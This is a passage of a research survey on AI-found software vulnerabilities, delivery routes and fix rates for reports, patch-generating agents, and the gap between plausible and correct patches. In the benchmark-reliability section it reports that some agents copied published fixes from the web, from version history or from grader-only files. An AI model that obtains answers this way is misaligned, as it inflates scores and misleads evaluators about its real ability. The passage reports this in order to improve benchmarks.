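Lbath and colleagues grouped reports by how they reached the code's owner and compared the share in each group that led to a fix. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source projects, is built into the participating projects' own work. Curated programmes send a smaller number of chosen findings to outside maintainers, while bulk programmes send large numbers. The bulk programmes include syzbot, which fuzzes the Linux kernel automatically, and Patch the Planet, run by Trail of Bits. Lbath and colleagues took the counts for Patch the Planet and Anthropic from the Trail of Bits programme page and Anthropic's disclosure dashboard in November 2026.

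| Route | Programme | Reports | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's workflow | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Curated | Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Curated | Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Curated | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| Bulk | syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Bulk | Anthropic, checked by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
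| Bulk | Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Bulk | XBOW on HackerOne, to June 2025 | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Bulk | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of the curated reports but only 5% to 26% of those sent in bulk. The programmes differ in much more than how they deliver reports, so this comparison cannot establish that finders should send fewer, better-chosen reports.

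Some of the reports, including some of XBOW's, were false and needed no fix. The flaws also differ in severity, and a maintainer will rush to fix a dangerous one but may leave a trivial one for months. A large company with a security team can respond faster than a volunteer. The counts also cover different periods. By the February 2022 count, developers had had at least a month, and mostly much longer, to act on Project Zero's reports, whereas some of Anthropic's may have reached maintainers only days before the latest count.

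The two fuzzing services make a somewhat fairer comparison. Both predate language models, both report crashes that a machine found, and both counts allow 90 days. OSS-Fuzz did almost three times as well as syzbot. That fits the idea that reports work better inside the owner's process, but OSS-Fuzz covers many projects that chose to take part, while syzbot covers a single enormous one. A proper test would randomly assign each finding in one set to a delivery route.

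The same difficulty arises with Anthropic's two groups of reports. Maintainers fixed 25% of the reports that an outside firm had checked and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. Checking may have helped, but the direct reports may also have been newer or less serious, or gone to projects that asked for all their reports at once and are still working through them.

Owners who scan their own code seem to do better. Lbath and colleagues note that Mozilla, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft all shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate after scanning their own code. These companies control the search and the repair, and can stop searching when repairs fall behind. Still, the number of fixes does not show how many flaws remain.

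A backlog can also stay hidden in the usual statistics. In a sample of advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports to software vendors, the median time to a fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. That median covers only the flaws that vendors eventually fixed, so it excludes a report that nobody has opened, however long it has waited.

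### Growth in public vulnerability records

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own number. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 new records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly total nearly quadrupled from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October.

Few of these records name an AI system as the finder. There were 268 in 2025 and 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, about 2.6% of that period's records. The true share is almost certainly higher, because most records don't list the tool the finder used and only 43% of the 2026 records name any finder. At curl, for example, every recent report involved AI. Because of these gaps, the catalogue cannot show how much of the growth comes from AI, and some of the people Lbath and colleagues cite argue that other causes contribute.

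Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, after never growing by more than 1.3 times in any year since 2019. Records from third parties such as bounty programmes rose only 1.6 times. Vendors had always had access to their own code, so new tools are a plausible reason for the change. People with no earlier credits received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025, as one would expect if AI tools let less experienced people find flaws.

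The flaws also look more serious. Issuers and official raters scored 56% of the records from July to October 2026 as high or critical, compared with 46% in 2025. In Stenberg's experience, nearly everything curl receives is low or medium, but curl is unusually well audited. The number of records in the catalogue also depends partly on decisions like curl's recent one to call fewer bugs vulnerabilities.

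### The dispute over whether the surge will end

Some practitioners expect the surge, popularly called the "vulnpocalypse", to pass once agents have gone through existing code. Alex Gaynor, a software security engineer, disagrees. Lbath and colleagues cite his July 2026 essay, *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, and Stenberg for the view that fixing one bug after another will never bring the problem under control.

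The number of reports depends largely on how many old flaws exist and how quickly programmers add new ones. A hypothetical project has 1,000 old flaws, and its programmers add 20 a month. Each month auditors find a tenth of the flaws in the code, and maintainers fix all of those. Reports start at 100 a month, fall to about 43 after a year and eventually settle at 20, when the code still contains 200 flaws. If a better model then finds a fifth of the flaws each month, reports double at once.

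The optimists could therefore be right about the surge while Gaynor is right about the security of the code. The example also favours the optimists by assuming that maintainers fix every flaw auditors find. With fix rates of 5% to 26% in bulk programmes, many known flaws stay in the code. A fix can also miss a similar mistake nearby. Stenberg has noticed that researchers use AI to look for omissions in curl's fixes as soon as it announces them.

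Old flaws account for part of the current growth. Lbath and colleagues found that, among bugs where the age of the code is known, people reported 6 to 11 times as many severe bugs at least ten years old per month in July to October 2026 as in 2025. Old bugs also made up a larger share of all records with a known age, as expected if agents are clearing a backlog that built up over decades. But we can't tell from rising numbers how large that backlog is, and the age is known for only 2% to 3% of records outside the Linux kernel. The monthly total was still climbing in October, and curl's maintainers expect no relief for at least several months.

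Earlier research also does not settle whether mature software runs out of vulnerabilities. A 2005 study found no clear sign of this, while a 2006 study of the OpenBSD operating system found a decline after years of audits.

If individual fixes are not enough, developers can try to remove whole types of flaw. Memory-safe programming languages prevent the kind of overwriting that endangered the photo program. As Android's developers adopted one for new code, memory errors fell from 76% of the platform's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. The benefit would be much smaller for curl, which is written in C. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed so far in 2026.

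## Writing the fix: how patch-generating agents work

Memory-safe languages prevent some flaws in new code, but flaws in old code still need fixing one at a time. Agents can now write many of these fixes. All seven AIxCC finalists built systems that did so, and Zhang and colleagues found that each system uses the same basic loop of writing a change, testing it, and trying again if the test fails. Most also check whether a passing change duplicates an earlier one before submitting it.

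### From a crash to a candidate fix

Suppose a fuzzer has found a photograph that crashes the photo program. The agent starts with the crash report, which shows the line that wrote outside the reserved memory and the function calls that led there. It searches the code for where the caption's length comes from and finds that the program reads this number from the file without checking it. That missing check is the root cause, the mistake that makes the crash possible. Four finalists used a separate component to diagnose the root cause before another part of the system wrote a fix.

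The agent then writes its change as a list of lines to remove and add. The system applies the change, compiles the program, retries the photograph that caused the crash and runs the project's own tests (one team, 42-b3yond-6ug, skipped the tests). The first attempt might not compile because the agent got the name of a constant wrong. The second might stop the crash but fail a test because the new check also rejects a valid caption of exactly 256 characters. The model receives each error message and tries again. Trail of Bits had a dedicated agent that studied each failure and advised the other agents on what to change. If the third attempt passes everything, the result is a plausible patch.

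Every patch attempt needs a new build, which can be slow. Wireshark took about eight minutes to compile even on a 128-core machine. One of Team Atlanta's patching agents could fix a particular Wireshark flaw in the laboratory, but building used up most of the 30 minutes the team allowed per flaw. Team Atlanta and Shellphish reused compiled code between attempts to save time. Some systems also tested each attempt against a single proof of vulnerability and ran the remaining proofs only before submission.

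One patch should stop every crash caused by the same flaw, so four finalists looked for the smallest set of patches that stopped all known crashes. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits recalculated this set whenever a new proof arrived and submitted new patches immediately. Shellphish waited at least an hour, which gave it a better chance of finding one patch that could replace two, but its patches lost value in the meantime.

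Patches sometimes fixed bugs the team had not found. In the project with five overflows in one long function, three systems patched overflows for which they had no proof. Some had recognised the same mistake in several places and corrected every instance together.

### What the agent needs to know

An agent can start with fairly little. In Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), each agent received the project's code and build tools, the input that caused the crash and the crash log, and searched for anything else it needed. Most of the AIxCC finalists gave their models extra help:

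| Information available to the model | Finalists using it |
|---|---|
| Crash report | 7 |
| Results of the agent's own code searches | 7 |
| Errors from failed patches | 7 |
| Index of where the code defines each function and variable | 5 |
| Static analysis reports | 4 |
| Observations of the running program, for example from a debugger | 4 |
| Contents of the proof file | 3 |
| Advice on the particular type of flaw | 2 |

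Leaving a small piece of code out of a model's input can make its patches fail. During the 2024 semifinal, Team Atlanta had trouble patching a flaw in Nginx, a widely used web server, because the model had not been given two short data type definitions. Only 5 of 20 patches compiled without the definitions, compared with 18 of 20 when they were included. The team later trained a small model to choose which code to give the patching model.

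Watching the program run helps when the cause isn't clear from the code alone. A debugger can pause the photo program just before the copy and show that the length is 5,000. The agent can then trace that number back to the function that read it.

### Patching without a proof

A proof of vulnerability produces the crash report that starts the diagnosis, and it also serves as a test for the patch. Without one, an agent may "repair" code that a check elsewhere already makes safe, and break something that worked. It also has little way to tell whether its change helped, because the program already ran normally on every available input.

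Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse wrote some patches without proofs, since some flaws are easy to spot in the code but hard to trigger. A team could score with such a patch because the organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs. All three limited the risk by submitting these patches late. Theori waited at least 45 minutes and went ahead only if its patches for proven flaws had been succeeding. Fuzzing Brain waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse until the last half hour.

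Theori and Fuzzing Brain also had low patch accuracy in the final, at 31.7% and 23.3%, compared with 83.8% for Team Atlanta. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the inaccurate patches to bursts of submissions on one or two tasks, which probably happened because the systems wrote patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. The contest counted a redundant patch as inaccurate even if it worked, so patching without proofs may not be the reason for the low accuracy.

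### One agent, several specialists or competing agents

Three finalists used a single agent design and varied how they ran it. Fuzzing Brain had 23 strategies that gave the model different amounts of code and background knowledge. 42-b3yond-6ug tried 16 combinations of prompt contents and temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Lacrosse started with cheap models and moved to more expensive ones when the cheap ones failed.

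Trail of Bits and Theori divided the work among specialised agents. At Trail of Bits, one agent diagnosed the flaw, another chose a strategy for fixing it, a third wrote the patch and a fourth studied failures. At Theori, a main agent wrote the patches and called on a second agent when it needed information about the code.

Team Atlanta and Shellphish each ran patching agents with entirely different designs on the same flaw. Team Atlanta had eight agents, including two existing coding agents, and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed its checks. Running eight agents gave it more chances to get a plausible patch, but it did not compare the candidates. Shellphish had two designs, kept every candidate patch and ranked them before choosing one.

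Team Atlanta won the most points for patches, but the breakdowns in rival systems make the scores a poor guide to which design was best. Zhang and colleagues provide a more useful comparison. They gave two simple agents the same 63 planted flaws, with a proof of each flaw, and had experts check the results. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a basic patching agent from Team Atlanta's system. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

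Across three runs each, Claude Code correctly fixed 33 flaws and MultiRetrieval fixed 31, which together covered 36 distinct flaws. The seven finalists together fixed 43, including 16 that both simple agents missed, but failed on 9 that at least one simple agent fixed. The simple agents had an easier job because they received every proof and did not have to manage dozens of tasks at once. Still, their results suggest that much of the contest's patching did not require an elaborate design.

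They were also cheap to run. Model charges came to $119.53 for Claude Code and $221.69 for MultiRetrieval, or about $1.90 and $3.50 per flaw. Checking each agent's patches took another person-week.

### Ten agents on the same 63 crashes

In February 2026, Team Atlanta repeated the test with models newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It tested ten combinations of model and scaffold, using Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot as the scaffolds. Each combination had one run, with up to three attempts per crash, and reviewers examined all 630 results by hand.

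| Agent | Crashes correctly fixed | Share of plausible patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 33 of 63 (52%) | 62% |
| Weakest results, February 2026 | about 36 (57%) | about 60% |
| Best results, February 2026 | about 45 (71%) | about 80% |

The table probably understates the progress because the 2025 figure combines the successes of three runs. But even for the best agents, about one in five plausible patches was wrong.

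Changing the model usually made more difference than changing the scaffold. Replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 brought the clearest improvement. Copilot did slightly better than Claude Code when both ran Opus 4.6, and slightly better than Codex when both ran GPT-5.3 Codex, so a developer's own scaffold was not necessarily the best one for its model. These differences were only a few patches and could be due to chance, because each combination ran only once.

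The team then combined the agents in groups of three to ten. For each crash, it collected a group's plausible patches and had Copilot with GPT-5.3 Codex choose the one most likely to be correct, telling it only that the candidates had passed the automatic checks. On crashes where at least one candidate was wrong, Copilot's choices were correct more often than the patches of any individual agent in the group, except at group sizes seven and eight, where they tied with the best agent's.

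Groups of three gave the best results on average. One trial with eight agents did better by one patch, but adding agents did not reliably help, and the cost rose in proportion to their number. Team Atlanta does not give the cost in dollars.

Selection is useful even when it only ties with the best agent, because a maintainer can't know beforehand which agent will do best. Team Atlanta thinks selection works because comparing the candidates exposes their weaknesses. A patch that only hides the crash looks worse beside one that fixes the cause. Selection still fails if every candidate is wrong.

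### When the scaffold gets in the way

A harder test shows that the scaffold can matter a great deal. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ code, all of which had their correct fix outside the functions listed in the crash report. The flaws came from real projects, but the researchers moved them into newer versions of the code and rewrote the surrounding lines so that a model could not simply repeat a published fix from memory. A patch passed only if it also stopped related crashing inputs and preserved the program's normal behaviour.

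The table shows seven of the agents. OpenHands is an open-source, general-purpose scaffold. Team Atlanta's Atlantis, Trail of Bits' Buttercup and Theori's RoboDuck are AIxCC systems that the researchers ran with newer models.

| Scaffold | Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | Both of these models | 48.4% |
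| Buttercup | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.7% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.6% |

With the same model, Codex solved twice as many tasks as RoboDuck. OpenHands improved by less than that when it switched from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Team Atlanta may have found smaller differences between scaffolds because it compared only general-purpose ones, which largely let the model decide how to work.

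The competition systems restrict the model more. One of Atlantis's patching agents can change only a single function, and RoboDuck may end its run when a patch fails to apply. Buttercup's search component failed to find the relevant code in 23.5% of tasks, which left the system without a patch. Shen and colleagues think some of Atlantis's fixed procedures made up for the poor planning of earlier models but limit newer ones. Teams that build specialised scaffolds may therefore have to remove old restrictions as models improve.

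Spending more on each task helped very little. The experiment cost about $6,500, or $2.77 per attempt. The limit was $5 per task for most agents and $20 for Atlantis. When the researchers raised the limit to $25 for three agents, Codex improved only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and the other two gained about as little. Sixty-seven of the tasks went unsolved by all 11 agents.

### Flaws that agents fix easily, and flaws they don't

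Agents do best when the crash report points to the mistake and the fix is clear from the nearby code. Missing bounds checks, like the one in the photo program, are the standard example. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the simple agents also added missing checks for empty values and fixed file-handling code that checked a file's path before decoding it. They could often correct unsafe settings in parsers for XML, a common document format, though some attempts left out one of the necessary settings. These unsafe settings can let a malicious document make the program fetch outside files.

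Endless loops are much harder to fix. The program stops responding instead of crashing at a particular line, so the report contains little information about where to look. Seven of the Java flaws in AIxCC went unfixed by both the finalists and the simple agents, and four of these were endless loops. A common mistake was to stop the loop after an arbitrary number of repetitions, which leaves the faulty logic in place. Another of the seven involved a text-matching rule that takes extremely long to run on certain inputs. Models could not reliably work out the worst case, and Zhang and colleagues suggest giving them a specialised tool for it.

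Agents also struggle when the cause lies far from the crash. Shen and colleagues describe a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a function is passed 15 or more values, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list. In one situation it miscounted and left them unpacked, so another part of the program treated an ordinary value as a list and crashed. The developer corrected the compiler, whereas the agent added a check where the program crashed. The check stopped that crash but left the miscount in place, and a similar operation elsewhere could still fail.

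In 92 tasks from an older benchmark, developers fixed the bug outside the functions named in the crash report. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol still changed one of the functions named there in 64% of its patches for these tasks.

Crash reports can also point to the wrong file. The web server library Mongoose combines many source files into one before compiling, but the crash reports pointed to the separate files. The simple agents patched the separate files but not the combined file that the program used. Some AIxCC finalists got these fixes right.

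Other fixes depend on rules that experienced developers know but that aren't clear from the nearby code. For example, Wireshark has a function that returns a network packet's declared length. An attacker controls that number, so it is unsafe to use when deciding how much memory to allocate, but many agents in Team Atlanta's test still relied on it in their patches. For a flaw based on one in Log4j, a Java logging library, many agents limited a dangerous lookup feature to approved connection types, when the correct fix was to disable it completely.

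### Patching agents in everyday use

*Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, October 2025) presents Google DeepMind's patching agent. In its first six months of development, the project contributed 72 security fixes to open-source software, including projects of up to 4.5 million lines. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submission. The agent can produce useful fixes, but Popa and Flynn do not report how many patches reviewers or maintainers rejected, so its success rate is unclear.

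CodeMender can use a debugger, search the code, run fuzzers and compare the program's behaviour before and after a change. A separate critic, also based on a language model, checks changes for unintended effects so that the agent can correct them. In one case, the crash report described a memory overflow, but the agent traced the cause to the way the program kept track of nested XML elements and wrote a patch that changed only a few lines.

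CodeMender can also strengthen code before anyone has found a flaw. Popa and Flynn used it on parts of libwebp, an image library, to add annotations that make the compiler insert bounds checks. They say these checks would have made it impossible to exploit a libwebp flaw that attackers used against iPhones in 2023.

In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how OSS-Fuzz now passes the crash details and relevant code to CodeMender, which investigates several possible causes in parallel. The system then checks that the patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's tests. Maintainers receive the patch with the report. They can opt out, and Google sends no patches to projects whose rules restrict AI-written code.

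The service covers only memory-safety flaws in C and C++. These suit the patching loop well because the fuzzer supplies an input that reproduces the crash. Google's engineers still review each patch during the beta, though Kilian and Ingram call this temporary. Google also offers CodeMender to businesses, and Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* describes a version that simulates attacks to confirm flaws before fixing them.

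Google's Chrome team uses several agents on each fix. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), one agent writes several candidate patches and a critic agent picks the best. The two then revise it together, much as a programmer and a reviewer would. Other agents write tests and check that they work on the systems Chrome supports. A developer reviews the result only after these steps. Google says the test-writing agents can save up to weeks of developer time.

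Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Language models now write candidate fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities, but Google does not say how many of the 1,072 came from agents or how many candidates developers rejected. Chrome's developers also write files that explain which parts of the browser should trust which others, and the agents that search for flaws read these files. Such files could help patching agents with the unwritten rules that caused trouble in Wireshark.

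Even a correct fix may need adapting, because many users run older versions of the software. If last year's version of the photo program keeps its caption code in a different file, someone has to change the patch to fit, which programmers call backporting. PortGPT is an agent that backports patches for the Linux kernel, whose developers maintain several older releases alongside the newest. The original patch already shows what was wrong, so the main difficulty is finding the corresponding code in the older release and making the fix work there.

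## Checking the fix: why passing the tests is not enough

Suppose two agents each write a fix for the photo program. The proof of vulnerability is a photograph whose file gives the caption length as 5,000 characters, while the program reserves room for 256. One agent makes the program reserve room for 8,192 characters. The other makes it compare the stated length with the reserved space and reject the file if the caption will not fit. Both versions compile, neither crashes on the malicious photograph, and both pass the project's tests, which use only ordinary photographs.

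Both patches are therefore plausible, but only the length check is correct. A correct patch removes the cause of the vulnerability without changing the program's intended behaviour. The larger space does not remove the cause, because a caption whose stated length is 9,000 characters still makes the program write over neighbouring data.

This problem is older than coding agents. In 2015, Qi, Long and colleagues analysed systems that generated many changes and kept those that passed a set of tests, and they distinguished plausible patches, which pass the tests, from correct ones. Smith and colleagues described the same weakness that year as overfitting, because such a patch fits the tests used to select it but may not work beyond them. Attacks are easier to check than patches because, as Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) point out in *CWE-bench*, a working attack is proof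 of its own success.

### What reviewers found in the AI Cyber Challenge

Zhang and colleagues tested two simple agents on the 63 planted flaws, using a model from early 2025, and the results show how far plausible and correct patches can differ. Software first checked that each patch compiled, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests. Two reviewers then examined the patches independently.

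| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a patch that passed every automatic check | 53 | 57 |
| Flaws with a patch that reviewers accepted | 33 | 31 |
| Flaws where the passing patches were all wrong | 20 (37.7%) | 26 (45.6%) |

MultiRetrieval got more patches past the automatic checks than the other agent but fixed fewer flaws, so ranking the two by patches that passed would have favored the wrong one. The table may also understate the error rate of a single attempt, because it combines three runs and counts a flaw as fixed if any run produced a correct patch.

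The accuracy of the seven finalists' own patches ranged from 23.3% to 100%. The last column shows what each team did beyond compiling its patches, replaying a proof and running the project's tests.

| Team | Patches counted | Accurate | Further checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% | Model as judge, five minutes of fuzzing |
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 83.8% | Model as judge |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79.2% | None |
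| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75.0% | None |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3% | None |
| Theori | 63 | 31.7% | None |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 23.3% | Model as judge and 25 seconds of fuzzing, only for patches without a proof |

Shellphish's perfect score is based on 11 patches. A system that was right 80% of the time would get 11 in a row right about once in 12 tries. Zhang and colleagues attribute the score to strict filtering and to the particular flaws Shellphish patched, and do not conclude that it had solved the problem. Strict filtering also reduces the number of accurate patches delivered. Team Atlanta delivered about 31, while Shellphish delivered 11. Theori and Fuzzing Brain, at the low end of accuracy, produced most of their inaccurate patches in bursts on one or two tasks.

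These rates come from the contest's scoring, so they are not directly comparable with the reviewers' verdicts on the simple agents. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the more accurate systems tended to test against several proofs, fuzz the patched program or have a model reconsider the patch. But the seven teams differed in almost everything else, so this is only a hint about which checks work.

### Five ways a passing patch can be wrong

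Zhang and colleagues sorted the simple agents' wrong patches into five groups:

- Wrong cause. The patch suppresses the crash and leaves the mistake behind it, as the arbitrary limits on endless loops did.
- Incomplete fix. The patch closes one route to the flaw. In systemd, a collection of core Linux programs, a faulty memory function left behind a pointer to memory that the program had already given up. The agent cleared the pointer in code that called the function, when the repair belonged inside the function.
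- Changed behaviour. A patch for the image library libavif stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Calculating a colour there depends on neighbouring pixels, which the patch mishandled.
- New bug. In shadowsocks, a program that relays internet traffic, one added instruction made part of the text-encoding code unreachable.
- Missing knowledge. One Wireshark flaw lay in code for a protocol that industrial cameras use. A correct fix required knowing how the project handles certain standard memory addresses, and the agents did not know it.

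The groups need different checks. Testing with additional malicious inputs can expose an incomplete fix, but it would never reveal a wrong colour, because a wrong colour does not crash the program.

### Harder tests in 2026

Newer models still write many wrong patches when the fix is complicated. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. The company chose flaws whose complete fixes required changes in several places. The models made 6,480 attempts, and the researchers excluded 400 in which a model appeared to look for the published fix.

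Of the other 6,080 patches, 26.0% removed the vulnerability cleanly. Another 20.1% removed it but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid inputs along with malicious ones. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, added a new one or did both. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%.

When the models received carefully checked information about the flaw and its fix, 31% of their patches were clean, compared with only 15% when the information was wrong about the cause or the direction of the fix. A confident but mistaken diagnosis in a vulnerability report can therefore make a patching agent that reads it much less reliable. Even with a perfect diagnosis, most patches for hard flaws are still wrong.

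Even the patches that removed the vulnerability were often fragile. More than a third of them blocked the way to a dangerous operation instead of making the operation itself safe. In Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications, user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions without restrictions. Both models often tried to neutralise certain characters in the input. A better fix replaces the component with a restricted one, which also protects against inputs that nobody anticipated.

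An attempt cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including automatic validation. If each model had produced clean fixes at the overall rate of 26%, one clean fix would have cost roughly $8 with GPT-5.5 and $11 with Opus 4.8. Someone would still have to pick out the clean fix from about three bad ones, and 1Password did not include that work in the cost.

The 26% figure covers six flaws chosen for their difficulty, and results varied widely among them, so it is not a success rate for patching in general. After publication, critics told 1Password that its constraints, such as default tool settings and cost limits, may have reduced the agents' performance.

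PatchBench, the benchmark by Shen and colleagues, covers more flaws and shows how the apparent success rate falls as checks are added. The table gives the share of its tasks that passed each check for three of the 11 agents, along with the averages across all 11. Variant inputs are other inputs that trigger the same flaw.

| Agent | Original proof | Variant inputs | Normal behaviour | Everything |
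|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

On average, replaying only the original proof made the agents look 1.83 times as successful as they were. It also ranked some of them in the wrong order. GPT-5, for example, stopped far more of the original crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

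Shen and colleagues examined the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later test. In 41 of them, the agent had added a narrow check close to the crash, so related inputs could still reach the flaw by another path. PatchBench deliberately uses flaws whose cause lies away from the crash, which makes this mistake more likely than with ordinary flaws.

Developers' own tests lead to a similar conclusion. When developers fix a bug, they often add a test of how the corrected program should behave. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected such tests for 112 old bugs in 84 projects and ran them on patches by three generations of Claude models.

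Claude Sonnet 4.0's patches stopped the original proof in 77.7% of cases and passed the developers' test in 43.8%. For Opus 4.7, the newest of the three models, the figures were 90.2% and 60.7%. Among the patches that stopped the proof, 43.7% of Sonnet 4.0's and 32.7% of Opus 4.7's failed the developers' test. Newer models therefore repair code correctly more often, but someone who only replayed the proof would think the problem was nearly solved.

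A patched program can fail one of the developers' tests even when it is no longer vulnerable. In PHP, a language for building websites, the range() function lists the values between two endpoints. It crashed when one endpoint was of an unsuitable type. The developers corrected the rule for treating mixed endpoints, such as a number and a piece of text. A more defensive patch would raise an error just before the point of the crash. Both patches stop the crash and pass the old tests, but the defensive patch rejects some mixed pairs that PHP is supposed to accept, which would break websites that rely on them.

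In CWE-bench, agents have to find the flaw as well as fix it. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues at Collinear AI planted new vulnerabilities in open-source projects to make 250 tasks. Each agent received the code and a threat model but was not told what was wrong or how many places were affected. A patch had to block the researchers' attacks and keep the existing functions working.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, succeeding in 67% of single attempts. It solved 79% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but a company would benefit from the extra attempts only if it could tell which one had worked. The researchers could tell because they had written the attacks and the tests. The failures also include flaws that the agent never found, so the result does not mean that a third of its patches were wrong.

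### When the benchmark itself is wrong

A benchmark can overstate an agent's skill if the agent can find the answer. Le and colleagues found runs in which agents copied a published fix from the web, from the project's version history or from files meant only for the grader. Checking the version history is what a sensible developer would do with a recurring bug, so in that case the mistake was in how the researchers had set up the test.

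Models may also remember fixes from their training data. Shen and colleagues compared patches for an older benchmark of 300 public flaws with the developers' originals, looking at wording and structure. About 25% of the agents' patches were similar enough to suggest memorisation, compared with 11% when the same models worked without tools on a short extract of code. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed the older benchmark's single-proof check 97.3% of the time. In PatchBench, which uses rewritten code, the share of probable copies fell almost to zero.

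Grading errors can also make agents look worse than they are. In one of Le and colleagues' runs, an agent fixed a flaw correctly and also improved a test in a file that the developers had changed. The grader could not insert the developers' test into the altered file, so it recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run. In the main experiments, the grader therefore restored the test files before adding the developers' versions.

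Small differences in the instructions also affect scores. Telling Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each project raised the share of C and C++ proofs its patches stopped from 72% to 92%. The share of patches passing the developers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%, a difference of two patches out of 25. Scores from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare without knowing what the agents were told in each.

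CWE-bench avoids some of these problems by cutting off internet access and keeping 150 of its 250 tasks private. Agents' scores on the public and private tasks differed by only 2.7 percentage points on average. The benchmark's graders also reject the fixes that developers published for earlier flaws in the projects, so an agent cannot pass by repeating one from memory.

### What each check catches and misses

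A patching system should at least replay the proof. Replaying catches patches that miss the flaw entirely or change a file the program never uses. But it cannot distinguish the photo program's length check from the larger reserved space, because both handle a stated length of 5,000 without a crash.

Testers can distinguish a full fix from a partial one by trying variants of the input that caused the original crash. They could make photographs with stated lengths of 300, 9,000 and a million, and a patch that only enlarged the space would fail on two of them. For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues ran a fuzzer for ten minutes on close variants of the original crashing input. This produced a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, compared with four from ten minutes of general fuzzing. Variants can still miss a related flaw elsewhere in the program, such as the same careless copy in the code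 that handles the photographer's name.

Project tests check whether the program still works, but developers usually wrote them before anyone knew about the flaw. In Le and colleagues' comparison of models, between 94.6% and 97.3% of the patches passed the existing tests, including many that failed the developers' new test. In PatchBench, an average of 79.9% passed, so existing tests sometimes catch mistakes. How much they catch depends on whether they run the code that the agent changed.

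Comparing the program's output on harmless inputs before and after the patch can catch some problems that the tests miss. For example, an agent might "fix" the photo program by discarding every caption. Malicious captions could then no longer crash it, and the patch might pass the project's tests if they check only the pictures. Running the old and new versions on a few hundred ordinary photographs and comparing the results would reveal the missing captions.

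PatchBench shows that a patch can stop a vulnerability and still break the program. In assimp, a library for reading 3D models, Claude Code stopped an overflow by rewriting a loop, but the new loop changed the number of faces in the model. When Shen and colleagues left out the output comparison, the agents' average success rate rose by 8.1 percentage points. They read the 18 Codex patches that only this comparison had rejected and found that all 18 were wrong.

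The researchers could compare each patch with a correct one, whereas a maintainer can only compare it with the vulnerable program. That comparison still catches the missing captions, but some correct fixes are supposed to change the output, so someone has to decide whether each difference is damage or part of the repair.

Fuzzing the patched program searches for new ways to make it fail. It can catch an incomplete fix that the prepared variants missed, and memory errors that the patch introduced. But it needs a fuzz target that reaches the changed code, and a few minutes may not be enough for inputs with a complicated structure. It also misses wrong results that cause no crash. Patches that cause new crashes on harmless inputs seem fairly uncommon, since 95.7% of the PatchBench patches passed a check for them.

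A model acting as judge can read the patch and assess whether it addresses the cause. This helps with flaws that don't cause a crash to test for, and it can reveal that the code for the photographer's name contains the same mistake. Lbath and colleagues report that, on one benchmark of real fixes, a model's verdicts agreed with careful human reading 85% of the time.

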